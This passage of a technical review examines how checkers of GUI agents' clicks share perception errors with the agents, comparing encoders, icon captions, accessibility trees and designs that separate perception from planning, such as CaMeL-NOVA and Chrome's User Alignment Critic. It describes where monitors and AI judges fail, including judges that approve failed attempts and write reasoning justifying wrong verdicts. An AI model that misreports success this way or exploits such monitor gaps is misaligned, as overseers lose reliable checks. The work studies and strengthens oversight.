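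*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., 2024) shows how sharing an image encoder could lead models to share errors. Tong and colleagues collected "CLIP-blind pairs", which are visibly different images that the encoder CLIP represents with nearly the same numbers. They found them by searching for images that CLIP placed close together but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, placed far apart. The images in a pair differ in ways such as orientation, written text or the presence of a particular feature (a lid on a bin, for example). Complete vision-language models also tended to struggle with the kinds of difference that were hard for CLIP. If an encoder gives a bin and an archive box the same numbers, no language model can tell them apart from those numbers, whoever trained it.

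Tong and colleagues chose images that CLIP confuses, so their test shows that such failures exist but not how common they are. They proposed adding features from a second encoder, while others retrained CLIP itself. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) brought CLIP's embeddings closer to DINOv2's but gained only two to three percentage points on the blind pairs, with one version rising from 12.6% to 15.6%. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports higher average scores than the original CLIP and an earlier retraining method, but its version still left many pairs unsolved.

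### Models that don't use what the encoder records

More recent work suggests that a different encoder would prevent only some of the errors. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six models with a mix of encoders. The LLaVA models use CLIP, Idefics3 uses SigLIP, and the Qwen models use their own. Zhang blurred the part of each image that the question was about and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next word changed. The probabilities hardly changed for 40–97% of the images, depending on the model and the test.

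Different models tended to ignore the same images. The rank correlation of their sensitivity averaged 0.51 for pairs from the same family and 0.37 for pairs from different families. The lowest value was 0.20.

To find where the information was lost, Zhang took 83 images on which one model, Qwen3-VL, had ignored the blur. For each of the six models, a simple classifier given only the encoder's output distinguished blurred images from clear ones with 72–79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The encoders' outputs therefore contained information about the blur, but the models' answers changed for only 2–11% of these images.

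A model that ignores part of an image may still answer correctly from the rest. Qwen3-VL made more errors on the images it was least sensitive to than on the others in one test, and fewer in another. The 0.37 is therefore not a correlation between errors and does not belong in the formula for joint misses.

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 images and tested whether the evidence for the right answer was present inside the model. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, with cautious lower limits of 78% and 61%. If these figures held for a checker, replacing only its image encoder would address a minority of its errors.

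A sharper picture may help a checker more with small icons than the results from photographs of objects would indicate. Phoulady and Phoulady's zooming results suggest that lost detail matters a good deal on crowded screens.

When errors arise after the encoder, a shared language model is the greater concern. Kim and colleagues' results for two Llama models show that a vision model can keep nearly all of its language model's errors on text. A shared language model could also explain the higher correlation within families that Zhang found on images. But models of one family also share training data and methods, and neither study separates these causes.

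Training on another model's labels could have a similar effect. If two companies train on captions from the same third model, and that model mislabels a certain bin as an archive box, both companies' models may learn the mistake. Goel and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and found that the stronger model improved more when the two had differed before training. They did not measure how many of the weaker model's errors it learned.

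For comparison, repeated runs of the same vision-language model often share errors. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models three times per image on following paths, with a sequence of eight colours as the answer. When two runs of one model both failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42–74% of cases, depending on the model. A sequence of eight colours can be wrong in many ways, so these matches are mostly stable misreadings that a second attempt won't remove.

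### What to look at besides the vendor's name

None of these studies measured shared errors on software screens. The research on screens offers only hints, such as the left-hand bias in Jahin and Parvez's tests and the mistake that three models shared in the Dock example.

A developer can start by asking which base model and image encoder each product uses, whether either vendor trained on the other's outputs, and what size of screenshot each model receives. Vendors of commercial models often don't publish these details, which only help narrow the choice anyway. The final choice should depend on how often the checker repeats the agent's misreadings in testing.

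For this test, the developer collects icons that the agent has misread and an equal number that it has read correctly, and asks each possible checker what they show. The agent's own model should take the test as well. Suppose there are 200 icons of each kind, with these invented results:

| Possible checker | Repeats the agent's misreading | Misnames an icon that the agent read correctly |
|---|---|---|
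| The agent's own model, asked again | 150 of 200 | 6 of 200 |
| A strong model from another company | 110 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| A small open-weight model | 50 of 200 | 60 of 200 |

The strong model repeats 40 fewer misreadings than the agent's own model and raises almost no extra false alarms. The small model repeats far fewer, but it would interrupt the user on nearly a third of the correct clicks, so it would suit only actions that are hard to undo.

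Zhang's blurring test also works on a single checker. The developer blurs the icon at the click point and asks the question again. If the model still answers "an archive box", it is guessing from the surrounding toolbar, and another model that sees the same toolbar may well make the same guess. The developer needs to repeat both tests when either vendor releases a new version, because a more accurate checker may also have become more like the agent.

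## Experiments on putting icons and screens into text

A checker can judge an agent's click from a text list of the elements on the screen, without looking at the screen itself. The list can come from a vision model that describes the pixels or from the application's page structure. Both kinds of list have made agents more accurate in some tests, but there is much less research on whether a checker that reads the list will catch the agent's misreadings.

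### From a screenshot to a list

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent*, described the captioning method that several later systems have adopted or tried to improve. Many earlier tools for describing screens needed the app's own list of elements, but OmniParser needs only a screenshot. It works in five steps:

1. A detector draws a box around everything that looks clickable. Lu and colleagues trained it on about 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages and took the correct boxes from each page's DOM.
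2. A text reader finds the written words and their positions.
3. The program merges the two sets of boxes, drops those that overlap by more than 90%, and prints a number beside each of the rest.
4. A captioning model looks at each icon, cut out of the screenshot, and writes a short description of what it does.
5. A vision-language model receives the task, the numbered screenshot and the list of texts and captions, and answers with a number. The program clicks the centre of that box.

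For the landlord's message, part of the list might look like this:

| Box | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Text reader | Rent for June |
| 8 | Captioner | Archive the message |
| 9 | Captioner | Move the message to the bin |

If the agent answers "9", a checker can compare the caption with the user's request without seeing the picture. It will catch the wrong click only if the caption is right. If the captioner also misidentified the bin as an archive box, the list would contain "Archive the message" twice, and the checker would have no basis for rejecting the click.

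The wording of a caption also affects what a checker can catch. Before Lu and colleagues trained their captioner, it described one icon as "a grey and white image of a gear wheel". Afterwards it wrote "Settings." The second caption is more useful to an agent, but it is an interpretation of the picture rather than a description. A checker could suspect that an icon is a bin from the caption "a box with a lid and a handle", but not from "Archive the message".

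### How much the captions helped

Lu and colleagues first tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4V could match an instruction such as "click on 'settings'" to the right numbered box. It got 79 of 112 instructions right with only the numbered screenshot, and 105 when it also had the list of texts and captions. The list helped most on crowded screens, raising accuracy from 62% to 90% where there were more than 40 boxes.

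They then used ScreenSpot, an older and easier related benchmark to ScreenSpot-Pro. The table shows GPT-4V's accuracy with and without the list, using the same general-purpose detector both times.

| Screen | Text elements, without → with list | Icons, without → with list |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 92.7% → 94.8% | 49.4% → 53.7% |
| Desktop | 64.9% → 89.3% | 26.3% → 44.9% |
| Web | 77.3% → 83.0% | 39.7% → 45.1% |

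Average accuracy rose from 58.4% to 68.7%, and Lu and colleagues' own detector raised it further, to 73.0%. These figures don't isolate the effect of icon captions, because the list also contains the words from the text reader. The largest gain was on desktop text, where the text reader probably accounted for most of the improvement. Lu and colleagues also trained the captioner on icons from ScreenSpot, which supplied the screenshots for the 112-instruction test, so the captions may be less accurate in a program that the captioner has never seen.

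Singh, Singh and Khanna ran a cleaner comparison in *TRISHUL* (2025). Their system needs no training of its own. It finds elements with a general-purpose segmentation model and a text reader, groups them into regions such as toolbars, and uses a vision-language model to describe what each element does. For the comparison, they removed only these descriptions and kept the text reader's output.

| Model | Test | Without descriptions | With descriptions |
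|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | ScreenSpot | 53.4% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o | ScreenSpot | 69.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4V | VisualWebBench | 56.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | VisualWebBench | 60.2% | 68.0% |

The descriptions helped in every case, though the VisualWebBench test has only 103 items. The newer model, GPT-4o, gained less from them.

Singh and colleagues could not reproduce OmniParser's published ScreenSpot score of 73.0% with GPT-4V. They measured 66.9%. Their results for OmniParser with GPT-4o are identical in all six categories to those Lu and colleagues published for GPT-4V, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o results come from a new run. The comparison between OmniParser and TRISHUL is therefore less reliable than the comparison within TRISHUL.

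Microsoft reports that a second version of OmniParser raised the ScreenSpot-Pro score of GPT-4o, which could barely locate small icons, from 0.8% to 39.6%. Phoulady and Phoulady's figure of 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra suggests that the strongest current models have much less to gain. In *ProjGuard* (2026), a study of safety monitoring for agents, task completion was slightly lower with numbered marks on the screenshot, falling from 59.0% to 56.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from 61.5% to 56.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

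### Errors that a caption passes on

Captioning an icon is itself a perception step, and it can produce errors that a look at the whole screen would not. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the task was to find more information, and the right target was an icon with three dots. The captioner called it "a loading or buffering indicator". Three dots can mean either "more" or "loading", and the captioner was given only cropped icons, both in training and in use. Singh and colleagues address this by describing each icon together with nearby text. However, the same vision-language model writes the description and then chooses the element, so it may repeat a misreading when it chooses.

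A correct caption can also fail to identify the target. Lu and colleagues show a screen with seven alarms, each with its own "enable" button. GPT-4V picked the wrong one because the list described all seven in much the same way. Similarly, in a mail program with a bin icon beside every message, a checker that reads "Delete message" would approve deleting the wrong message unless the list also links each icon to its row.

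The captioner's training labels are another source of error. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether each cropped image was an app icon and, if so, describe its likely function in a sentence. They trained the captioner on 7,185 pairs of images and answers collected this way. If GPT-4o mislabeled a certain style of bin icon as an archive box, the captioner may well have learned the same mistake. An agent that runs on GPT-4o and a checker that reads OmniParser's captions would then look like two different systems but could both misread the icon.

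More recent work also uses such labels. In *What's Missing in Screen-to-Action?* (2026), an agent must write down the location, meaning and function of each relevant element before it acts. The prompts for identifying and describing the key elements list GPT-4o as an example of the model to use. Nobody has published a count of how many of the labelling model's mistakes a captioner repeats.

The detector could also inherit errors from page structure. *CUA-Suite* (2026), a collection of recorded computer work, notes that DOM trees often miss controls that a program draws directly on a canvas. If a detector was trained on DOM boxes, the missed controls had no boxes in its training data, so it may have learnt to ignore them. A caption list and a page-structure lookup would then miss the same controls.

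Labels from another source should reduce the inherited mistakes. People checked the annotations in *CUA-Suite*, which include descriptions of what icons do. *CUA-Suite* suggests using them to train captioners that can tell a "play" button in a music player from a "run" button in a programming tool. A small independent project, *OmniParser Florence-2 Fine-tuned Icon Captioner*, retrained OmniParser's captioner on 1,970 icons from Font Awesome, a widely used icon set, with synonyms for each icon as labels. It also added training examples of similar-looking icons to reduce confusion between them. But because it started from OmniParser's captioner, some of that captioner's mistakes may have survived the retraining.

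### Words from the application

Page structure provides words directly, such as the bin button's name, so a vision model doesn't have to infer them. Several studies have compared agents that receive screenshots, page structure or both.

*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of tools for OSWorld's desktop tasks, then removed one at a time. The agent could also write code in every condition. *ProjGuard* compared screenshots with screenshots plus the accessibility tree. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) compared the tree alone with the tree plus screenshots, in about 105 runs each on a calendar site. The table gives the scores for ordinary task completion.

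| Model | Screenshots | Page structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with code tools | 62.8% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.0% | – | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | – | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | 12.5% | 8.6% |

Each row comes from a separate test, so the rows can't be compared. Adding page structure to screenshots helped two of the three models tested this way. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also tested with page structure alone, and adding screenshots made no clear difference. Wang and colleagues put the change for GPT-5.4 within the normal variation between runs, and the difference for Gemini was not statistically significant.

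*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch et al., 2026) tested agents on insurance approvals and similar paperwork, using imitation hospital and insurer websites. The agents generally completed more tasks with the accessibility tree than with screenshots. But every control on the test sites had a stable identifier, and Bedi and colleagues note that real portals rarely provide anything so clean, so the advantage would probably be smaller on a real hospital's system.

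The format in which an agent receives the structure also affects its performance. *A11y-Compressor* (2026) reorganised the accessibility tree and removed repetition, which raised an agent's success rate from 15.6% to 20.7%. Two of its three changes lowered the rate to 13.4% when used alone. Using the structure also takes time. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that it can add thousands of tokens (word fragments) to every step, and that programs with many elements, such as the LibreOffice suite, are slow to produce it. A checker that looks up a single click point doesn't need most of that text.

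### Missing, stale and wrong names

How much of the screen the page structure covers depends on the program. *AUTO-Explorer* (2025), a tool that explores Windows programs by itself, normally reads them through UI Automation, Windows's accessibility interface, but it had to use a text reader for everything in Adobe's Premiere Pro and Acrobat Reader, and for text in PowerPoint's main workspace. *UFO2* (2025) reports that older and custom-built programs often draw important controls in ways that bypass the accessibility interface completely. Wang and colleagues point out that even a well-built program may leave items in a long list out of the page structure until they scroll into view.

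The checker may also receive only part of the structure. The instructions for AI judges in *AJ-Bench* (2026) warn that a long accessibility tree may be cut off and tell the judges to assume nothing about the missing part. A checker without such a warning might conclude that a button doesn't exist when its entry was only cut off.

The structure a checker has read becomes outdated if the program then changes. Controls can move, disappear or be replaced by new ones with the same name. Wang and colleagues' tool therefore looks up the target control again immediately before each action. If the original control is gone, the tool does not act, even if a control with a similar name has replaced it.

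Names can also be wrong. A programmer might copy the code for the archive button to make a delete button and forget to change the name. A checker that reads the structure would then approve a click on the delete button, although a model that looked at its bin icon might not. In one task Wang and colleagues recorded, the accessibility data omitted a value the agent had entered, but a screenshot showed it. None of these studies measured how often names are wrong in ordinary software, so a developer would have to sample the programs the agent will use. Deliberately false names are a separate problem, because an attacker can choose where to put them.

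### When a text route adds a second reading

Whether words give the checker an independent reading depends on who wrote them and what the agent relied on. The table covers the case where the agent clicked the bin because it mistook the bin for an archive box or relied on a list that mislabeled it as one.

| Agent's evidence | Checker's evidence | Does the checker repeat the misreading? |
|---|---|---|
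| Caption list | The same caption list | Yes |
| Screenshot | Captions by the agent's own model | Often, though a closer crop may help |
| Screenshot | Captions by another captioner | If both learnt the same mistake |
| Screenshot | Names from the page structure | Not if the button has a correct name |

In the first arrangement, captioning only moves the shared source of error from the two models to the captioner. Using a model from another family to judge the list would not help, because that model never sees the icon. The agent built by Foerster and colleagues has a similar limit, since the call that tests a condition can't detect an error in the description it reads.

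Systems that combine the two sources can restore the shared link without anyone noticing. *UFO2* merges the controls that Windows reports with those that OmniParser finds in the screenshot and gives the agent a single list. A checker that reads the same list gets independent names for the controls Windows reports, but for the rest it has only the OmniParser captions that the agent also sees.

Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong clicks because it misread a caption. The checker looks up each element in the page structure and misses 2% of the wrong clicks on named controls. When a control has no name, the checker falls back on the agent's caption and misses every wrong click. If 20 of the wrong clicks are on unnamed controls, the checker misses about 22. If 60 are, it misses about 61. A checker that objected whenever a name was missing would miss fewer than two in either case, but it would also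 block every correct click on an unnamed control. That may be acceptable for payments and deletions, but it would be impractical for ordinary browsing.

This calculation depends on whether controls without names are also harder to recognise by sight. One result from Liu and colleagues' tests of *Tactile* suggests that they might be. They divided desktop tasks by whether the important controls had useful accessibility data. Without *Tactile*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex completed 45.2% of the tasks with good data and 27.8% of those with limited data. With *Tactile*, it completed 55.3% and 33.3%. The programs with poor data may have had harder tasks, and the study didn't separate misread icons from other failures. Still, page structure may be unavailable on the screens where the picture is hardest to read.

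A checker with access to both sources may still use the same one as the agent. Wang and colleagues let four models choose between them. GPT-5.4 used accessibility data for 80% of its calls to the desktop tools, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and mouse or keyboard input for 94%. If the agent and the checker both run on models that mostly use screenshots, they may never consult different evidence. To prevent this, the developer has to restrict the checker's tools, or at least require the checker to look up the page structure before giving a verdict.

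### Do pictures and words fail on different cases?

Almost all of these experiments measure accuracy, which reveals little about joint misses. In *ProjGuard*, for example, GPT-5.2 failed 41% of the tasks with the accessibility tree and 41% without it, but those rates don't show whether it failed the same tasks each time.

The closest evidence about checkers comes from *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which compared AI judges' verdicts on whether a web agent had completed its task with those of human experts. Judges that saw only screenshots had higher precision, meaning they were more often right when they declared a success. Judges that saw only accessibility trees had higher recall, meaning they recognised more of the real successes. In a check on clicks, the equivalent would be a smaller share of wrong approvals with screenshots and fewer false alarms with accessibility trees.

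That suggests the two kinds of judge make different errors, but it could also happen if the judges with trees were more lenient. They might have approved every run that the judges with screenshots approved, plus some other good and bad runs. Recall would rise and precision would fall, but the second judge would catch none of the bad runs that the first had wrongly approved. The judges also assessed whole tasks, for which the final result matters more than the identity of one icon.

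The same study found that judges given both screenshots and trees did worse than judges given only screenshots. The extra evidence seems to have distracted them. This is a reason to try two checkers, each with one source, instead of one checker with both, although *AgentRewardBench* did not test that arrangement. No judge's precision exceeded 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge approved had failed. The judges were from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may handle mixed evidence better.

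None of these studies reports how often a checker that reads a picture and a checker that reads text approve the same wrong click. Their errors might be expected to differ because a badly drawn icon doesn't change the button's name in the page structure. This is a good argument if the names are correct, but it is much weaker if the text checker reads captions, because captions depend on the same drawing.

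*GUI-360°* (2025) contains part of the data needed for a direct test: screenshots and the matching accessibility data for each step of recorded tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Researchers could run an agent on these screens, collect its wrong clicks, and give the picture to one checker, the captions to another and the page structure to a third. For each pair of checkers, they would count the wrong clicks that both approved. Also measuring the share of controls without a usable name would show whether the page-structure checker fails on the icons that the others misread. The test would produce a measured joint miss rate, where there is now only an argument about mechanisms, but the result might not carry over to a mail program whose controls have worse names.

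## Experiments on separating what is seen from what is chosen

Reading the page structure gives a checker a different source of evidence. A developer can also keep the screenshot but have one model identify what is on the screen and another choose what to click. This could help if a model's idea of the right action distorts its reading of the screen, or if a misreading would otherwise shape the whole plan.

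### Four ways to divide the work

In one design, a planner names the element in words and another model finds it. Foerster and colleagues describe one such agent, Agent S2, in which a worker model writes the next action as a sentence and "grounding experts" turn the sentence into a click. How much the second model adds depends on how the sentence describes the element. If the planner has mistaken the bin for the archive box and writes "click the archive icon", the second model has to look for an archive icon itself and may find the right one. If the planner instead writes "click the second grey icon above the message", the second model will find the bin.

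In *GUI-Actor* (2025), the agent proposes several regions to click, and a separate small vision-language model selects among them by scoring each one on a screenshot with the proposed place marked. The second model can correct a bad first choice by the agent, but it can't pick a target that isn't among the proposals.

The other two designs withhold information. In one, a checker describes what is at the coordinates before it receives the agent's intention, and a text model then compares the description with the intention. In the other, the planner never sees the screen and relies on another model to look at it.

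| Design | What becomes independent | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|
| Planner names the element, another model finds it | Finding the element, if the name states its purpose | The planner's misreading, if the name states a position or appearance |
| One model proposes clicks, another selects | The choice among the proposals | The set of proposals, and usually the screenshot |
| Checker describes the click point, text model compares | The description, which the agent's intention can't influence | The source of evidence, if the checker uses the agent's screenshot |
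| Planner never sees the screen | The plan, which a misread screen can't influence | The perception model's reading, if every branch and click relies on it |

### A complete plan written in advance

Foerster and colleagues call their agent CaMeL-NOVA. It adapts CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for text-based agents, to screens. Their aim was security, since a planner that never sees the screen can't follow instructions that an attacker has placed there. The agent works as follows:

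1. A language model, the privileged planner, receives the user's request and a list of functions. It writes a complete program with a branch for each situation it expects.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs information about the screen, the interpreter calls a quarantined vision-language model, which can return a summary or coordinates but can't change the program.
3. A function called verify_hypothesis gives a language model two texts, the observation and a condition that the planner predicted. The model returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
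4. The interpreter follows the branch for that result. If the branch contains a click, it asks the vision model to find the element that the planner described, then clicks there.

The programs are long because the planner has to anticipate so much. They averaged 213 lines, 41 function calls and 40 branches, and about half of each program consisted of fallbacks that did not run.

One published plan, written by OpenAI's GPT-5, is for the task "Browse the natural products database." It first gets a short summary of the screen from the vision model. It then tests the summary against three conditions: that a website is open, that the desktop is showing, and that the browser is on an empty search page. The plan follows a branch only if the result is OK, so UNKNOWN has the same effect as FAIL. After a click, however, the plan continues if the result is either OK or UNKNOWN. For a click that is hard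 to undo, a developer could use UNKNOWN as the signal to ask the user.

The three tests all depend on one summary, so they don't provide three independent pieces of evidence. If the vision model described an open website as the desktop, the results would be FAIL, OK and FAIL. These results would be consistent with each other, but the agent would take the wrong branch.

The plan also has two ways to find a button, one through the screenshot and one through the page structure. It tries the page structure only if the screenshot search finds nothing. This helps when the vision model misses a button, but not when it returns the wrong one.

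### What the task results show

Foerster and colleagues ran the agent on tasks from OSWorld. For their main comparison, they used 60 tasks that ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B had already solved on its own. They made UI-TARS the perception model and compared CaMeL-NOVA with a simpler version without the verify_hypothesis function. They also tried two other perception models on the same tasks. A task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

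| Version and perception model | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler version, UI-TARS | 6.7% | 18.3% | – |
| CaMeL-NOVA, UI-TARS | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL-NOVA, OpenCUA-32B | 36.7% | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| CaMeL-NOVA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.3% | 55.0% | 68.3% |

Within three attempts, CaMeL-NOVA solved 58.3% of the tasks and the simpler version 18.3%. The planner was blind in both versions, so the 40-point difference doesn't measure the effect of separation. It doesn't isolate the effect of the comparison step either, because CaMeL-NOVA's planner was also prompted with detailed advice on structuring plans, dismissing cookie notices, rewording failed searches and exploring a website before leaving it. Any of this advice could have produced much of the gain.

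A comparison with UI-TARS working alone is more informative about separation. Of the 339 OSWorld tasks that software can grade, UI-TARS alone solved 60 in one attempt. With the blind planner, it solved 51 in one attempt and 77 within three. Foerster and colleagues report an improvement of up to 19% for small models, but that figure compares three attempts with one, and their system also added a planner from a much larger model. These results therefore give no evidence that hiding the screen from the planner makes an agent more accurate.

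The loss was larger for a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone solved 109 of the tasks, and CaMeL-NOVA with Claude as its perception model solved 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. Part of that drop is expected, because some of the 109 were probably lucky successes that Claude would not repeat even on its own.

In a variant called Fides-NOVA, the planner writes one step at a time and can learn the yes-or-no results of its tests. With UI-TARS, this variant solved 33.3% of the 60 tasks in one attempt and 66.7% within five, close to CaMeL-NOVA's results. But it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA.

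After five attempts, the three perception models were within 3.3 percentage points of each other, a difference of two tasks. Foerster and colleagues conclude that the planner matters most. They also tried nine planners on 17 tasks, always with UI-TARS as the perception model, and the planners solved between 4 and 12 of them within five attempts. But UI-TARS had already solved every task in both sets, which removed most of the screens it couldn't read. The small difference between perception models on the remaining tasks is therefore weak evidence of how often perception fails in general.

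The three models didn't all fail on the same tasks. The results by application show that OpenCUA solved at least four tasks that UI-TARS didn't, and UI-TARS solved at least three that OpenCUA didn't. Differences between the plans may explain some of this, so these counts don't measure separate perception errors.

### Proposing several clicks and selecting one

Having a second model choose among several clicks is useful only if the right one is often among them. *MVP* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is. Adding a 28-pixel border to the screenshots in ScreenSpot-Pro moved the answers of GTA1-7B, a model trained to locate screen elements, by 193 pixels on average. About 7% of all answers changed from right to wrong, and about 8% from wrong to right.

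MVP uses this instability. It enlarges four regions of the screen that seem relevant based on the model's attention, and has the model predict a click point in each region and on the full screen. It then returns the centre of the largest cluster of points, assuming that correct points gather on the target and wrong ones scatter. This raised GTA1-7B's accuracy from 49.8% to 61.7%. MVP applies Ammann and Knight's data diversity to screenshots, whereas Phoulady and Phoulady's GroundCascade consults a second model when answers are unstable.

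With four views, at least one answer was right for 70.2% of the requests, so a perfect selector would have gained another 8.5 points. To train a selector, Zhang and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, about 20,000 screenshots with two to four numbered red dots on each. One dot was on the target and the others were placed randomly, and the model earned a reward for naming the number on the target's dot. The table shows accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro when this model chose among the click points.

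| Model that proposed the clicks | Largest cluster | Selector before training | Selector after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 61.7% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.5% | 62.7% | 65.3% |

Training improved the selector, but the trained selector beat the simple clustering rule in only one of the two cases, by 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues call the gain "marginal and inconsistent" and advise against the extra training.

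The way Zhang and colleagues built the selector may explain part of this result. In training, the wrong dots were in random places, whereas a real wrong click is often on something that resembles the target. Also, most of the proposals came from enlarged regions, but the selector saw the dots on the whole screenshot, so it may have had less detail than the model it was correcting. They didn't test either explanation. Their experiment shows that adding a second model to make the choice isn't enough, but a selector with better evidence might do more.

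Visual selection helped more in *AutoFocus* (Yao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). AutoFocus draws a star at the model's first answer and asks whether the star marks the requested element. If the reply is no, it samples several more answers, uses them to choose up to five regions to zoom in on, and gets a new click point in each region. It then draws each point on its own copy of the screenshot, and a model compares the copies and picks one.

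For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the full AutoFocus procedure raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro from 26.8% to 35.4%. Accuracy was 31.6% when AutoFocus took the answer in which the model had the most confidence, so the visual comparison added 3.8 points. This is compatible with the result from MVP, because MVP's selector was compared with clustering, which already uses the agreement between views, whereas AutoFocus's was compared only with the model's own confidence.

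Yao and colleagues note that different models can propose, check and select, and present this as a way to reduce a model's bias towards its own answers. In their experiments, though, a Qwen2.5-VL model of similar size to the base model both checked and selected. All three roles therefore went to the same model family when Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed the clicks. The 3.8-point gain shows the value of a second look, but doesn't measure the value of having a different model take it.

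Several newer systems share perception in the same way. *MHVF* (2026) uses a single model to propose regions, locate the target in them and score the resulting clicks. *GUI-Lens* (2026) uses one model with different prompts for locating and checking. Such systems can catch a click that changes when the picture shifts slightly, but are much less likely to catch a misreading that stays the same.

### When the checker sees the proposed answer

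All these visual checks show the model a proposed click together with the instruction. *AdaGround* (2026) draws a red circle at the click point *p* and asks whether it lies on the element that the instruction refers to. It turns the probabilities of the two possible answers into a score:

*v*(*p*) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If P(yes) is 0.6 and P(no) is 0.2, the score is 0.75. The checker sees an enlarged window around the point, so the encoding differs from the one used to answer from the full screen. When the score is too low, the system asks for a new answer based on different evidence. But the checker is still asked to confirm an existing answer.

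The best evidence that this is a problem comes from *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025). They asked models from more than 13 families, in at least 28 different ways, to judge whether agents had completed web, desktop and robot tasks. The models tended to approve failed attempts, which Andrade and colleagues call agreement bias. In the worst cases the models detected only half of the failures, and some wrote reasoning that justified the wrong verdict.

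Neither using a different model for the judge nor majority voting removed the bias, and it was stronger when the judge had to answer only "success" or "failure", as a veto requires. One judge with this bias recognised over 90% of the real successes, but that figure alone doesn't show that the judge was accurate, because a judge that approves everything would recognise 100%.

Andrade and colleagues reduced the bias by having the judge work in two steps. The judge first sees only the task and some partial information, such as the opening screenshot, and describes what a good attempt should look like. Then it sees the whole attempt and judges it against that description. This improved the detection of failures by up to 25 percentage points and overall accuracy by up to 14. When such a judge supervised UI-TARS on OSWorld tasks, the agent's completion rate rose by 5 percentage points.

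The gain suggests that seeing the attempt too early had stopped the judges from using their knowledge. The evidence for anchoring on a single click is less direct, because the judges assessed whole attempts and still saw each attempt before giving a verdict. The judges may also have wrongly approved some attempts because they missed a detail on the screen, without any pull towards agreement.

### Describing the icon before knowing the intention

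Andrade and colleagues' judge writes down its expectations before it looks at the attempt, whereas a checker can instead describe the icon before it learns the intention. The order could matter when the icon is ambiguous. A checker that knows only the coordinates (450, 320) has no reason to see the grey shape there as a box rather than a bin, but one that has just written "the archive icon looks like a box with a lid" may be more inclined to see a box.

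None of these experiments tests the second order. The closest is a step in CaMeL-NOVA in which a language model compares the vision model's written thoughts with the description of the element it was supposed to find. If the two don't match, the agent withholds the coordinates. This catches a vision model that has jumped ahead to another part of the task. But the vision model knew what it was looking for when it wrote those thoughts, so if it mistook the bin for the archive box, it would write that it had found the archive box, and the texts would match.

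A developer can test whether knowing the intention distorts a particular checker's reading by using clicks whose results are known. The same model checks each click in two ways. In one, it is told the intention and asked whether the click matches. In the other, it describes what is at the click point without being told the intention, and a text model compares the description with the intention. If the second procedure approves fewer wrong clicks and blocks no more correct ones, the intention had been distorting the checker's reading. Correcting any remaining misreadings would require a different model or source of evidence.

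### A checker that sees only metadata

In Chrome's User Alignment Critic, by contrast, the planner sees the page while the checker sees only metadata about the action. According to Parker's post of December 2025, Google built the critic with Gemini, which is also the planning model, so the two see different evidence but share a model family. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but says its task is simpler because it only approves or rejects actions. Google Cloud describes the critic in the same terms and adds that CaMeL partly inspired it.

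Parker publishes no results for the critic, such as how many wrong actions it misses or how many correct ones it blocks. Parker writes that Google tests Chrome's defences with automatically generated malicious sites and tracks how often the attacks succeed, but the post doesn't give the rates.

When the critic rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner, which can try again. This is more convenient than stopping, but if the planner keeps proposing wrong actions, the critic has more chances to miss one. If the critic misses 10% of wrong actions and the planner proposes three in a row, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, assuming the misses are independent. Chrome's planner can return control to the user after repeated failures, which limits the number of retries. Any system that tries candidate clicks until a checker approves one has the same problem.

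### Why one observation isn't enough

Consider two screens. On one, the agent is about to click an archive box, and the perception model describes it correctly as "an archive box". On the other, the agent is about to click a bin, which the perception model also describes as "an archive box". The user wants to archive a message in both cases. A text model that compares the description with the intention receives exactly the same words both times. If *D* is the description, *I* the intention and *S* the actual screen, then

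P(approve | *D*, *I*, *S*) = P(approve | *D*, *I*)

The verdict can't depend on which icon is really there. A text model that approves the correct click will approve the wrong one just as often, and it can't block more clicks on the bin without also blocking more clicks on the archive box. Using a stronger text model or one from another company makes no difference, as with a shared caption list. Separating perception from selection can keep the intention from influencing the description, but it can't correct a description that is wrong for another reason.

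The remedy is to give the checker its own observation. The plan for the natural products task happens to do this when it tests for a cookie notice. The test uses the page's list of elements instead of the summary, so a misread screenshot could not affect the result.

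## Tests of two-route checks on agents' actions

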